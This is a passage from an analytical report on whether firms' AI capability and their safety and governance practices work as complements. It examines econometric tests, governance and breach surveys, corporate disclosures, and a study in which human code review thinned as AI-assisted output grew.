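| R = 2 | 3.33, 2.67 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| R = 3 | 4.67, 3.33 | 2.67, 1.33 |

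When firms are free to spend more, those with more capability also have more safety, and the adoption test correctly identifies the two as complements. With a fixed budget of 4, firms with more capability have less safety, and the test wrongly identifies them as substitutes. The performance test can't correct this error. Safety always equals 4 minus capability in these data, so no statistical method could separate their effects.

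Differences in budget size cause the opposite error. If k = −0.5 and R = 1, a firm with a budget of 0.6 would buy 0.3 units of each activity, and a firm with a budget of 1.2 would buy 0.6 units of each. The richer firm has more of both, so the activities look like complements even though they are substitutes. Adjusting for total spending doesn't solve this, because among firms that spend the same total, a firm with more capability must have less safety.

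### A change in the cost of one practice

Athey and Stern propose using something that changes the cost or return of one practice and is unrelated to the hidden returns.

For example, a government might hold a lottery for grants that pay for monitoring software. Winning is unrelated to how well a firm is managed, so winners and losers should be alike in everything except the cost of monitoring. If more winners than losers then use AI, monitoring probably makes AI more valuable. In the example of the well-managed firms, where monitoring and AI did not affect each other's value, half of each group would use AI.

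In the theory section's example with R = 1, if the return to safety rises from 1 to 2, capability rises from 2 to 2.67 when k is 0.5 (complements), stays at 1 when k is 0 (neither), and falls from 0.67 to 0 when k is −0.5 (substitutes).

With profit data as well, a researcher can estimate the equation for performance together with those for the choice of each practice, as Athey and Stern recommend. In the worked example, the same k appears in the equations for profit, the choice of capability and the choice of safety. If the three estimates of k differ by more than chance would explain, the model is wrong somewhere, perhaps because firms aren't choosing the most profitable combination.

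A shared budget can still make this kind of test misleading. If the firm with k = 0.5 and R = 1 must keep its total at 4, doubling the return to safety makes it cut capability from 2 to 1.67. The researcher would see capability fall when safety became more attractive, and might conclude that the two were substitutes.

It is also hard to find events that affect only one practice. A law that requires firms to monitor their AI makes AI more expensive, so AI use could fall even if monitoring and AI use are complements. A cheaper language model could make both capability and monitoring cheaper, because firms also use language models to read logs and check outputs.

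### Three or more practices

Firms usually use several safety practices, and whether one of them complements AI may depend on another. Suppose the interaction effect between AI and monitoring is +4 in firms without tight access limits and −1 in firms with them, perhaps because a tightly restricted agent can do little damage. If half of all firms have tight limits, a test that ignores the limits would give an average effect of about +1.5, which indicates complements. A regulator who relied on this result would wrongly treat AI and monitoring as complements in the half of firms that have tight limits.

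Carree and colleagues therefore require the interaction effect to be at least zero both with and without the third practice, and above zero in at least one case. By this standard, AI and monitoring in the example are neither complements nor substitutes. Each extra practice doubles the number of conditions, so a study of AI, monitoring, evaluation and governance would need to test four conditions for each pair, with a stricter threshold for each to limit false positives.

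The method was checked on simulated data in which the true relationship between practices was known. The table shows how often three tests correctly identified two practices as complements, substitutes or neither. Each sample had 1,000 firms and three practices.

| Share of differences in performance that the practices explain | Every condition | All pairs, no three-way effect | One pair only |
|---|---|---|---|
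| About 90% | 98% | 93% | 86% |
| About 50% | 93% | 89% | 83% |
| About 10% | 56% | 61% | 64% |

The full test is best when the practices explain much of a firm's performance. When they explain little, it must estimate too many effects from too little information, and the simpler tests do better despite their bias. AI practices probably explain only a small part of most firms' profits, so the bottom row seems the most relevant. With 5,000 firms, all three tests are right 80% to 82% of the time in that row, so having more firms seems to matter more than which test is used.

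### Monitoring, bonuses and software

Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2012), in *Three-Way Complementarities*, tested whether three practices work better together: performance pay, HR analytics (called "monitoring" in the 2009 conference version of the study), and human capital management software, which helps firms track and manage employees' performance. The reasoning is that a firm can reward good work only if it can see who is doing it, and the software provides the data.

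The researchers applied both tests to 11 years of software adoption records and a detailed survey of pay and analytics practices for 189 firms. Firms that also had performance pay and analytics were the most likely to adopt the software. Adoption was associated with a large productivity gain when firms combined the software with the other two practices, and a smaller gain when they used it alone. According to NYU Stern's *New Research Offers 3-Part Solution to Increase Worker Productivity*, adopting the software was associated with 6% higher productivity, and adopting the whole system with 16%. The difference of 10 percentage points may include gains that performance pay and analytics produce without the software, so it can't be read as the interaction effect. But the study also compared the full system with pairs of practices, and found a disproportionately larger benefit from having all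 three.

Successful firms may simply have more money for software, in which case productivity should already be rising around the time of the purchase. Aral and colleagues found that productivity rose when the software went live, which could be years after the purchase, and not at the purchase itself. This is good evidence against reverse causation, but it doesn't rule out a common cause, such as a new head of personnel who gets a delayed system running and improves hiring in the same year.

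The researchers thought the estimates were large and suspected that firms with performance pay and analytics also had other useful practices not in the data. The study had no lottery or other outside event that changed the cost of only one practice, so it couldn't fully separate the effect of the three practices from the effect of other differences between firms that adopt them and firms that don't.

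The study is a useful model for research on AI because it follows firms over time and records when the technology started working. Its results are less informative about AI safety. The monitoring of employees was meant to raise output, while AI monitoring is mainly meant to prevent losses. The conference version also found that the complementarities came entirely from attracting better employees, which monitoring an AI agent wouldn't do, and not from making existing ones work harder.

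### Pairs of practices and whole systems

*The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (Ennen and Richter, 2009) reviewed 73 empirical studies of complementarity from 1988 to 2008. Of the 44 that tested links between a few individual practices or resources, 19 found complementarity in every relationship they examined, 20 had mixed results and 5 found none. Of the 29 that compared whole systems of practices, 24 found only complementarity.

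Research on personnel practices such as training, teamwork and incentive pay gives sharply different results depending on whether it tests pairs of practices or bundles. Three studies tested between four and ten pairs of practices each, and each found only one complementary pair. Three others examined much the same practices as bundles, and all found that the bundles improved performance.

Ennen and Richter conclude that complementarity is mainly a property of whole systems of practices, so a test of two practices may miss it. This is plausible and fits the theory section's example of a firm that loses money by adding only one of two practices. But good management could also explain the pattern. A firm with ten modern personnel practices is probably better managed than a firm with one, and researchers comparing bundles would attribute the effect of better management to the bundle. The review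 can't show which explanation is right, because it found no experiments and almost all the studies observed firms at a single point in time or only briefly.

The review also found that complementarity was more likely between different kinds of things, such as a firm's research skills and its alliances, than between similar ones. AI and monitoring are different, while automated monitoring and human review are similar. This is a reason to expect more complementarity between AI and safety work than among safety practices, though not a strong one, since none of the studies was about AI safety.

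### What a good test on AI would need

A good study of AI would follow the same firms for several years and compare each firm with itself over time. This removes the effect of differences between firms that don't change, such as a long tradition of good management. The study would still need to account for changes that affect both safety practices and AI capability at once, such as a new chief executive who favors both AI and careful controls.

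The study would also need separate measures of capability and safety. A yes-or-no question about AI use can't show what happens when a firm replaces a chatbot with an agent, so the researchers should record which models the firm uses, for how much of its work, and how much authority it gives them. Because a firm can have a written safety policy that nobody follows, it would be better to measure what share of the AI's actions the firm logs, how many outputs someone reviews, and how quickly staff respond to alerts. The researchers should date each control from when it starts working, as Aral and colleagues did with software. They should also ask whether AI and safety come out of the same budget.

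The benefit of safety practices is hard to measure because serious failures are rare. Suppose an unmonitored AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing a serious loss, and monitoring prevents it. Among 500 unmonitored firms, we would expect five such losses a year, but two or eight wouldn't be surprising. A one-year study could therefore easily get the value of monitoring wrong by half. Recording near misses, such as a wrong payment that a bank stopped in time, would provide more data. But unmonitored firms would miss many of them, so researchers would have to audit a sample of cases at every firm.

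Finally, the study needs an outside event that changes the cost of either capability or safety and reaches some firms before others. The European Union's delay of some deadlines in its AI law might qualify if it affected similar firms differently. A lottery for monitoring grants would be better. A separate event that affected only capability would let researchers check the result by testing whether a change in capability also changes safety practices.

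A large company could also run an experiment by randomly assigning 400 teams to four equal groups, which would get a more capable AI agent, extra monitoring, both or neither. The company could then estimate the interaction effect from the four group averages. Estimating it as precisely as the average effect of the agent would take about four times as many teams, because the interaction compares four small groups instead of two large ones. The experiment also couldn't show how the company would divide its budget, because the researchers would make that choice.

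## Whether firms that use more AI also govern it more

Nobody seems to have published such a study of AI yet. In most of the available surveys of executives and counts of company disclosures, firms that do more with AI also report more governance, a pattern called co-adoption. Governance may be making AI more profitable, but large, rich and well-managed firms may also just do more of both.

### How many firms have a policy

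Stanford HAI and McKinsey surveyed organisations about responsible AI in two successive years. The share with no RAI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. The share in which no department had the main responsibility for AI governance fell from 9% to 5%, and the share that gave this job to dedicated AI governance roles rose from 14% to 17%. (Stanford HAI's list of highlights has such roles growing by 17%, which seems to be a misreading of its own chart.)

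The survey probably overstates how common governance is. The latest round, reported in McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), covered about 500 organisations, and its respondents were directly responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or had expertise in it. A firm that has never thought about governing AI may employ nobody who fits that description. The previous round, described in McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, had more than 750 respondents, so some of the fall from 24% to 11% may come from a change in who answered.

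AI use was rising at about the same time. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 44% of organisations using AI were scaling it across the enterprise in mid-2026, up from 38% a year before. But these increases don't show that the same firms adopted both AI and governance, because the firms that wrote policies may not be the ones that expanded their AI. Surveys also disagree about whether governance is becoming more common. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites IBM figures in which five of six governance controls became less common between 2025 and 2026.

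A firm can also have a policy that changes little. McKinsey rates the maturity of firms' responsible AI practices on four levels. At level 2 a firm is still building the practices into its work, and at level 3 it has all the necessary ones in place. The average score rose from 2.0 to 2.3, and only about 30% of organisations reached level 3 in governance or in their controls on AI agents.

Across regions, more AI use doesn't clearly go with more governance. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, American firms were the most likely to use AI, ahead of British and German ones. Yet North America scored 2.2 for maturity, slightly below Europe at 2.3 and well below Asia-Pacific at 2.5. Thomson Reuters describes an analysis of 1,000 companies in which only 38% of those in the United States had published AI policies. Companies in Europe, the Middle East and Africa were the most likely to have done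 so, which Thomson Reuters attributes to pressure from regulators. If regulation explains much of the difference between regions, it could also hide a link between AI use and governance, or create a false one.

When Stanford HAI and McKinsey asked what got in the way of responsible AI, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training, 48% budgets or other resources, and 41% uncertainty about regulation. Only 14% named a lack of support from executives. The budget answer matters most here because, in the theory section, a firm with a fixed budget cut safety when AI became more profitable, even though safety and capability were complements. Nearly half of these organisations may be in a similar position, although people who run governance programmes have a reason to say they need more money.

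### How spending varies with the size of the firm

Large firms in the same survey expected to spend much more on responsible AI than small ones. About 80% of organisations with revenues under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million, while 41% of those with revenues of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more.

Large firms may still spend less relative to their size. For example, $25 million spent on responsible AI is about 0.08% of revenue for a company with revenues of $30 billion, while $1 million is 0.2% for a company with revenues of $500 million. The larger company may be just as careful, since one policy or logging system can cover many AI systems. The published results don't compare safety spending with what each firm spends on AI, so they don't show whether safety spending keeps up with AI.

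McKinsey also reports that organisations investing $25 million or more in responsible AI have higher maturity scores and are far more likely to say that AI adds over 5% to their operating profit. It concludes that this investment "is not a tax on innovation", but the data can't support that. Few smaller firms spend $25 million on responsible AI, so McKinsey is largely comparing very big firms with everyone else, and big firms are also further ahead with AI agents. Profits from AI might also be paying for the governance. The result is evidence of co-adoption among large firms, but it doesn't measure the interaction effect.

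McKinsey's comparison of firms with and without a clear owner for responsible AI is even less informative. Firms that give the job to a dedicated AI governance role or to internal audit and ethics score 2.6 for maturity, while those with no accountable department score 1.8. But the maturity score partly measures governance, so the comparison is nearly circular.

### Controls on AI that acts by itself

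It is harder to tell whether a firm that already has a chatbot adds controls when it moves to agents. Stanford HAI lists the AI risks that organisations consider relevant and those they are actively working to reduce.

| Risk | Organisations that consider it relevant | Organisations working to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions by AI | 44% | 29% |

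Nearly as many organisations are working to reduce inaccuracy as consider it a relevant risk. For autonomous or unintended actions, the risk most closely tied to authority exposure, the number working to reduce it is only about two thirds of the number who consider it relevant. This could mean that firms are giving AI more authority without adding matching controls, or that many expect to use agents but don't yet have any to control. Breaking down the answers by whether a firm uses agents would help to distinguish these explanations, but Stanford HAI doesn't do this.

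The survey also asked what stops firms from fully scaling AI agents, which comes closer to measuring the interaction effect. Concerns about security and risk were named by 62% of respondents, technical limitations by 38%, and gaps in the tools and controls for responsible AI by 36%. If these firms would use more agents once they could control them, then safety work raises the return to capability, and the two are complements. They are also complements in Choi's model, where a firm that can't buy security uses less AI.

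This is evidence about what managers believe, though, not what they do. A manager who blames security may be unsure that agents are worth the money, and 32% said the business value was unclear. Available safeguards may also be unable to settle some of the concerns. A better test would be whether firms that buy controls for agents then deploy more agents than similar firms that don't.

### Management quality as a common cause

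The clearest evidence about why the same firms might have both AI and governance comes from *More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), although the study didn't measure AI governance. It compared the management scores of 1,292 firms in 2020 with their use of AI in 2023. The scores come from the UK's Management and Expectations Survey and range from 0 to 1, based on how a firm solves problems, tracks its performance, sets targets, and trains and promotes staff.

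Better-managed firms were more likely to use AI. A firm whose management score was 0.1 higher in 2020 was about 2.6 percentage points more likely to be using AI three years later, after adjusting for size, industry, age, region and productivity. A little under a third of the firms compared used AI. AI use is unlikely to have caused the higher management scores, because the scores came first, and mostly before generative AI existed.

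The two parts of the score that best predicted AI use were tracking key performance indicators, such as sales or error rates, and setting targets. Coyle and colleagues call these "monitoring" practices, meaning that the firm monitors its own performance, not its AI. Such a firm might still govern AI better. It already collects and reviews figures, so logging an AI system's mistakes would take little extra work. If it holds particular people to its targets, it can also make someone responsible for a chatbot. AI use and AI governance could therefore go together in these firms even if neither made the other more valuable, as the last section showed with invented numbers.

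Researchers couldn't easily remove this bias by adjusting for a firm's use of other technology. The management score didn't predict the use of robotics, specialised software or specialised equipment, and its link with cloud computing was less than half as strong as its link with AI. When Coyle and colleagues adjusted for these other technologies, the link between management and AI hardly changed. They see this as a sign that AI needs particular management skills. Researchers testing whether AI and governance are complements therefore have to measure management itself.

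Another explanation, from Coyle and colleagues, is that AI was new in 2023, while most firms already used cloud computing. Good management may matter most while a technology is new and hard to use. If so, it should become a weaker source of co-adoption as AI becomes routine.

The measured effect is also fairly small. The coefficient implies that the share of firms using AI is about 7 percentage points higher in the better-managed half than in the other half, say 35% against 28%. Suppose that 60% of the better-managed firms have an AI policy and 20% of the rest do. AI users would then be only about 3 points more likely than non-users to have a policy. If a survey found a 30-point gap, differences in this score could explain only a little of it.

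Other differences between firms could add to the gap. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that public companies that adopted OpenAI's product for large organisations tended to have spent more per employee than other public companies on research, software, and selling and administration. Administrative spending usually covers lawyers and compliance staff, who also write AI policies.

The British study may also understate the role of management. It left out firms that said AI didn't apply to their business, which made up half of the matched sample, and badly managed firms may be more likely to say this even when AI would be useful to them. The survey also doesn't cover financial services, including banks, where regulators already require a good deal of monitoring.

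### Surveys that link governance to gains from AI

Consultancies that sell advice on AI have produced most of the evidence that governance benefits firms. Their survey respondents are rating their own organisations.

In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 respondents from organisations with at least 250 employees. Organisations that regularly assessed the performance and compliance of their AI systems were over three times as likely to report high value from generative AI.

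This result comes from comparing two groups of firms, but estimating an interaction effect requires four. Even if the assessments caused the whole difference, the result would show only that they benefit firms with AI, not whether they benefit a firm with agents more than a firm with a chatbot.

The assessments may not have caused the difference. A firm that is making money from AI can more easily afford to assess it. Measurement alone could also produce the result, because a firm that regularly checks how well its AI performs is better able to say that it gets high value from AI than a firm that gets as much value but never checks.

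The trade publication APMdigest quotes Gartner analyst Kjell Carlsson as saying that some governance practices "just help reduce risk and support legal compliance", while others also increase the value of generative AI. A survey of reported value will tend to favour the second kind, since a control against rare disasters appears to add no value in most years.

PwC (2025) surveyed 310 American business leaders in September and October 2025 and reports that 58% say responsible AI improves returns and efficiency. But the question asked what benefits they thought organisations "can gain" from it, so respondents could choose this answer even if their own firms had gained nothing. The result is therefore an opinion about responsible AI in general. It doesn't show whether firms that use more AI also govern it more, or whether governing AI changes the return on using it.

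PwC also found that 78% of respondents who placed their responsible AI programme at the "strategic" stage rated their firm very effective at setting and communicating its priorities, compared with 35% of those at the "training" stage. Respondents supplied both the stage and the rating, so those who think well of their programme will probably give high answers to both, whatever the programme does.

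The survey by Tinkoff and colleagues comes closest to measuring how deeply firms use AI. It compares 92 "high performers", respondents who attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant, with 1,429 others. In most business functions, the high performers were more than three times as likely to be scaling AI agents. They were also working to reduce more risks, including unauthorised or unintended actions by AI, and had more often decided when a person needs to check a model's output.

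This is fairly good evidence that advanced use and governance go together among successful firms. But choosing firms by their success can mislead, because the comparison group may include firms that scaled agents and added controls at great expense but made no money. The high performers also differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the contribution of governance. Nearly three quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned their workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others, and they were twice as likely to have senior leaders committed to AI.

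McKinsey already asked the same respondents about scaling agents and about human review, so it could sort them into four groups by their answers and compare the share in each that reports a gain in profit. This simple version of the performance test would still have the biases described in the last section, but it would at least measure an interaction between scaling agents and human review.

In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 36% of respondents said responsible AI policies had improved business operations, while 20% reported no significant effect. 19% said the policies got products to market faster, and 16% said they slowed them down. The respondents have a stake in the policies, so the share reporting delays may be too low. The answers also suggest that the safety tax differs a lot between firms and may be negative for some.

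### What companies disclose

The evidence from company documents is much less favorable. *Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026) used a language model to search the public documents of 2,972 mostly large companies for evidence of AI governance. The model recorded a practice only if a document stated it explicitly. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their own entries.

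| What the company reports | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any impact assessment for AI | 28% |
| Following a formal AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |

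(The Foundation and UNESCO also give 28.7% for the share that follows a framework, but their other figures fit 13%.)

Companies were much more likely to report a strategy or a committee than a working control. At the bank with the refund agent, a working control would be a clerk who can stop a payment, rather than a board that discusses AI twice a year.

Companies that publish an AI strategy are more likely to report governing AI too. About 27% of companies with a strategy said they followed a governance framework. The share for all companies was 13%, which implies only about 2% among those without a strategy. Safety practices also tended to be reported together. Of the 836 companies that reported an impact assessment, 28.7% also reported a human-oversight policy, compared with about 6% of the other companies.

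However, having a strategy is a weak measure of AI use, and some companies publish more than others. A company that devotes ten pages of its annual report to AI is more likely to mention a strategy, a framework and an oversight policy than one that gives AI a paragraph, even if the two run their AI in the same way. Willingness to publish is therefore another common cause of reported AI use and reported governance, though it doesn't affect the practices themselves.

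Size and industry could also explain much of the pattern. Among companies worth at least $50 billion, 60% reported an AI strategy, compared with 33% of those worth less than $2 billion. The largest companies were also more likely to have independent resources for AI ethics (16.4% against 6%). In communication services, 65% of companies reported a strategy and 34% a framework, compared with 25% and about 3% in energy. Companies that depend more on AI may need more governance, as complementarity would predict, but customers and regulators also watch AI more closely in some industries than in others.

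*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) reports similar figures for 100 of the largest American money managers. In their regulatory filings, 75 disclosed that they used AI, and 24 of those 75 disclosed a formal governance policy. Checking whether AI use and governance go together would also require the number of policies among the other 25. Even that number would reveal little, because a firm without AI has little reason to write an AI policy.

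### Why surveys and disclosures disagree

In the McKinsey survey, 89% of organisations have some responsible AI policy. In the public documents, 12.4% of companies have a policy on human oversight. The figures differ partly because a firm may have a policy on privacy or approved tools but none on human oversight. The samples also differ. People in charge of AI governance chose to answer McKinsey, whereas the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO selected companies whether or not they had anything to report.

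How a study treats missing information probably matters most. Companies have little reason to publish their internal rules, and some have a reason not to, because a published promise can be used against them in court. The Foundation and UNESCO therefore recorded missing information as insufficient, not as proof that a practice didn't exist. But a Thomson Reuters article about the results states that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", when in fact 72% didn't report any.

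*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) examined 9,821 annual reports from UK companies and found passages about harm from AI in only seven. In the McKinsey survey, 8% of organisations said they had experienced an AI incident. The samples and definitions differ, but the size of the gap suggests that companies rarely mention their AI incidents in annual reports.

Disclosures can also overstate what firms do, because a company can add a paragraph about AI risk to its annual filing without changing how it uses AI. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed over 30,000 annual filings by American public companies and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of the disclosures were generic or gave few details about how the company was reducing the risk.

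The true share of companies with a human-oversight policy is therefore probably above 12.4%. It is unknown how many of those policies staff follow, because neither kind of source covers what happens inside the firm.

### Studies that measure only AI use

Economists are measuring AI use in increasing detail but seem to have left out governance. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) compares studies of how AI affects firms. Many of these studies record only whether a firm uses AI, while some distinguish firms that buy AI from those that develop it, or one use of AI from another.

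Two studies of what firms need in order to benefit from AI also don't list AI governance. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI raises labour productivity in European firms by 4%, and finds that investment in software, data and training is important for getting the full benefit. Statistics Canada reports that Canadian firms with research departments, cloud computing, data analytics and technology training are more likely to adopt AI. Governance may still be important, since it may not have been in the data.

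Researchers could start by combining existing data. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) scores 510 large American companies from 1 to 5 on how deeply they used AI in each year from 2016 to 2025. By its scores, 21% were using AI in production or had integrated it deeply by 2025, up from 5% in 2022. Many of these companies are probably also among the 2,972 that the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO examined. Matching the two datasets would show whether companies that use AI more deeply report more governance, which would be more useful than asking whether they have an AI strategy.

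Yu and colleagues take their scores from annual filings, so the comparison would be between what companies write about using AI and what they write about governing it. A company that writes at length about AI might score highly on both measures. Companies may be more careful in those filings than in a brochure, because the law forbids materially false statements, but they can choose what to leave out.

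It might be better to add a few AI governance questions to the survey that Coyle and colleagues used. It already covers management, AI use and firm size, and many firms have answered it more than once. Economists could then compare equally well-managed firms and see whether those that expand their use of AI also add controls.

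## Whether firms drop safety practices as deployment speeds up

Most of the surveys in the last section counted firms that have a policy or a committee. Keeping a written policy takes almost no effort, so a firm in a hurry has little reason to scrap it. Such a firm is more likely to skip an approval step or approve things without really looking. The best evidence on this comes from surveys of firms that have suffered data breaches and from records of how programmers check AI's work.

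### Controls at firms that suffered a breach

IBM publishes a yearly study of data breaches, using interviews by the research firm Ponemon Institute. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was the first edition to cover AI governance. It examined 600 organisations breached between March 2024 and February 2025, and the 2026 edition examined 602 breached in the following twelve months. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) compares the controls in the two editions.

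| Control | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval process for AI deployments | 45% | 38% |
| AI governance technology | 39% | 33% |
| AI governance frameworks | 39% | 33% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Red teaming | 22% | 25% |

Over the same period, the share of organisations reporting a security incident that involved an AI model or application rose from 13% to 21%, and the share reporting an incident with shadow AI rose from 20% to 43%. IBM (2025) had already concluded from the first year's data that organisations were bypassing governance in favour of "do-it-now AI adoption". But its report doesn't compare fast adopters with slow ones, so it can't show that the fast adopters are the ones without controls.

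The controls may not even have become less common. The 2025 percentages cover only the 37% of breached organisations that had an AI policy, so the 45% with a strict approval process were about 17% of the whole sample. Neither ComplexDiscovery nor Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) mentions this when comparing the two years.

If the 2026 percentages also cover only organisations with a policy, the share of all breached organisations with both a policy and a strict approval process fell from about 17% to 12%, while red teaming stayed at about 8%. If the 2026 percentages instead cover all 602 organisations, they can't be compared with the 2025 ones, because nobody knows how many organisations without a policy had an approval process in 2025. Either reading is possible. Some organisations do have controls without a finished policy, since in 2026 more had access controls on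 their AI (40%) than had a finished policy (32%).

On the first reading, the table compares about 220 organisations with about 190. With groups of that size, a fall from 45% to 38% could easily be due to chance, even if Ponemon had picked both groups at random. It chose the organisations by judgement, so no margin of error applies. It also drew a new sample each year, so the figures can't show that any particular firm dropped a control. The rise in AI incidents is much larger relative to the sample and would be hard to explain by chance alone.

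Studying only breached organisations causes another problem, because firms with a control that prevents breaches are less likely to be in the sample. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 firms have an approval process, and that 10% of firms suffer a breach whether or not they have it. Half of the breached firms then have the process. A year later, 600 firms have it, but attackers have turned to AI systems and the process now halves the risk, so 5% of the firms with it and 10% of the others suffer a breach. Only 30 of the 70 breached firms, or 43%, have the process, even though more firms overall have adopted it. Attacks on AI became more common between IBM's two studies, so this effect could explain some of the fall.

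ComplexDiscovery also points out that IBM sells the kinds of security product its findings favour. IBM therefore has little reason to play down a gap in governance, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong. The researchers say their sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes, so controls may be rarer at other firms.

### Unfinished policies and missing controls

IBM's figures on policies are mostly compatible with the McKinsey survey in the last section, in which policies became more common, though at first they seem to contradict it.

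| AI governance policy at breached organisations | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 35% |
| In development | 22% | 33% |
| In place | 37% | 32% |

In both surveys, fewer organisations had no policy at all. The biggest change in IBM's data is growth in the middle group, and a respondent whose firm has a draft policy might well tell McKinsey that the firm has one. It is less clear why fewer organisations had finished their policies. Some may have written rules for chatbots and then reopened them when staff started using agents, which would suggest more work on governance. The change may also just reflect a different sample.

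Access controls are a better test of whether governance affects what an AI system can do. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that only 40% of the breached organisations used them on AI models and data. Among those with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls. If the two figures measure the same thing, about 32% of the breached organisations without access controls had an AI-related breach, compared with 4% of those with them.

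That would make access controls an excellent investment, but the real difference is probably smaller. The 92% refers to "proper" controls and the 40% to any at all, and a manager whose AI has just suffered a breach is unlikely to describe its controls as proper. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that many firms have deployed AI without a control that would have paid for itself. Like the mistaken firm in Choi's model, they may have underestimated what a breach would cost them.

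Research inside companies also finds more governance on paper than in practice. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. Practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI, the work had become more routine, and companies were adopting more toolkits, guidelines and policies. But practitioners often lacked the training, expertise and organisational support to use them well, and the tools often didn't fit their product or its stage of development.

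These studies describe obstacles better than they measure how many firms face them. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 people, and only two ran controlled experiments. About 80% included participants from the United States, but only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Most of the research was done before AI agents were widely used. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells AI, but that seems to give them little reason to exaggerate the problems.

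In an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, reported by IT-Online, 77% of organisations said AI adoption was already outpacing their governance, and 70% of executives said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. Most of the executives (80%) also reported a mandate from their chief executive to transform the business with AI.

However, executives can truthfully say that AI is outpacing governance even if their firm has cut nothing. The firm may have expanded its governance but expanded its AI faster, as in the theory section's example of complements. The IBM survey would need a question about whether governance had grown, not just whether it had kept up.

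IBM (2026) reports that 64% of the breached organisations planned to increase security spending after their breach, up from 49% in 2025. This may be a return to normal, since the figure was 63% in 2024. More than half planned to invest in security and governance tools for AI, which IBM describes as an 88% increase on the year before.

In May 2026, Ponemon surveyed the same organisations again, and 456 responded. Of the 356 that had heard about the hacking abilities of the newest AI models, 85% planned to spend more on security. IBM presents this as a rise from 64%, but the two figures cover different groups. A firm that fears attackers with better AI has a reason to spend more on security even if it uses no AI itself, so these plans are weak evidence about whether a firm's own AI and safety work are complements. It is also unclear how many of the plans will be funded in the next budget.

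### Code review at a company told to double its output

Software development is a good place to study what happens to checking when a firm speeds up, because programmers leave a record of who checked what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the product. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

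The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Automated reviewers filled most of the gap. The share of pull requests with any automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviewers also left written comments less often, on about 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

The totals look quite different from the shares because the number of pull requests grew so much. The next table applies the shares to that growth.

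| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Any human review | 89 | 211 |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Any automated review | 19 | 260 |

The company's staff reviewed more than twice as much AI-assisted work as before and commented on about two thirds more of it. But the number of changes that no person had reviewed grew ninefold, so checking rose in total but fell per change. Changes also took more reading, because their median length grew from 35 lines to 61.

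The company was short of reviewers' time, not money. It set no limits on what developers could spend on AI tools, and spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. But the reviewers were the same developers who were supposed to be writing twice as much. Their limited time resembles the fixed budget in the theory section.

The lighter review doesn't seem to have caused an obvious drop in quality. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They don't claim more than that, because somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it. These measures also miss outages, security holes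 and code that will be hard to maintain in two years.

It is also hard to say how much of the change in review was due to AI. He and colleagues estimated AI's effect on output by measuring how each developer's work changed after they started using it, and comparing that with colleagues whose AI use didn't change. They put the gain at about 1.5 times, based on the amount of AI use developers had reached by April 2026. They couldn't do the same for review because automated reviewers arrived for everybody at about the same time. After the mandate, 82% of pull requests got an automated review whether or not their author used AI that month. The evidence for a fall in human review therefore has no comparison group, and it comes from a single company.

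Reviewers don't appear to have approved AI-written code more readily than other code. Comparing changes by the same developer in the same month, He and colleagues found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. The AI-labelled changes received 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to approval. Reviewers' attention seems to have become scarcer for all code, including code written by people.

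*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers a wider but cruder comparison, covering public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI got a formal review from another person, and this hardly changed over the period. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI. The gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, so it seems to come from a small number of very active people.

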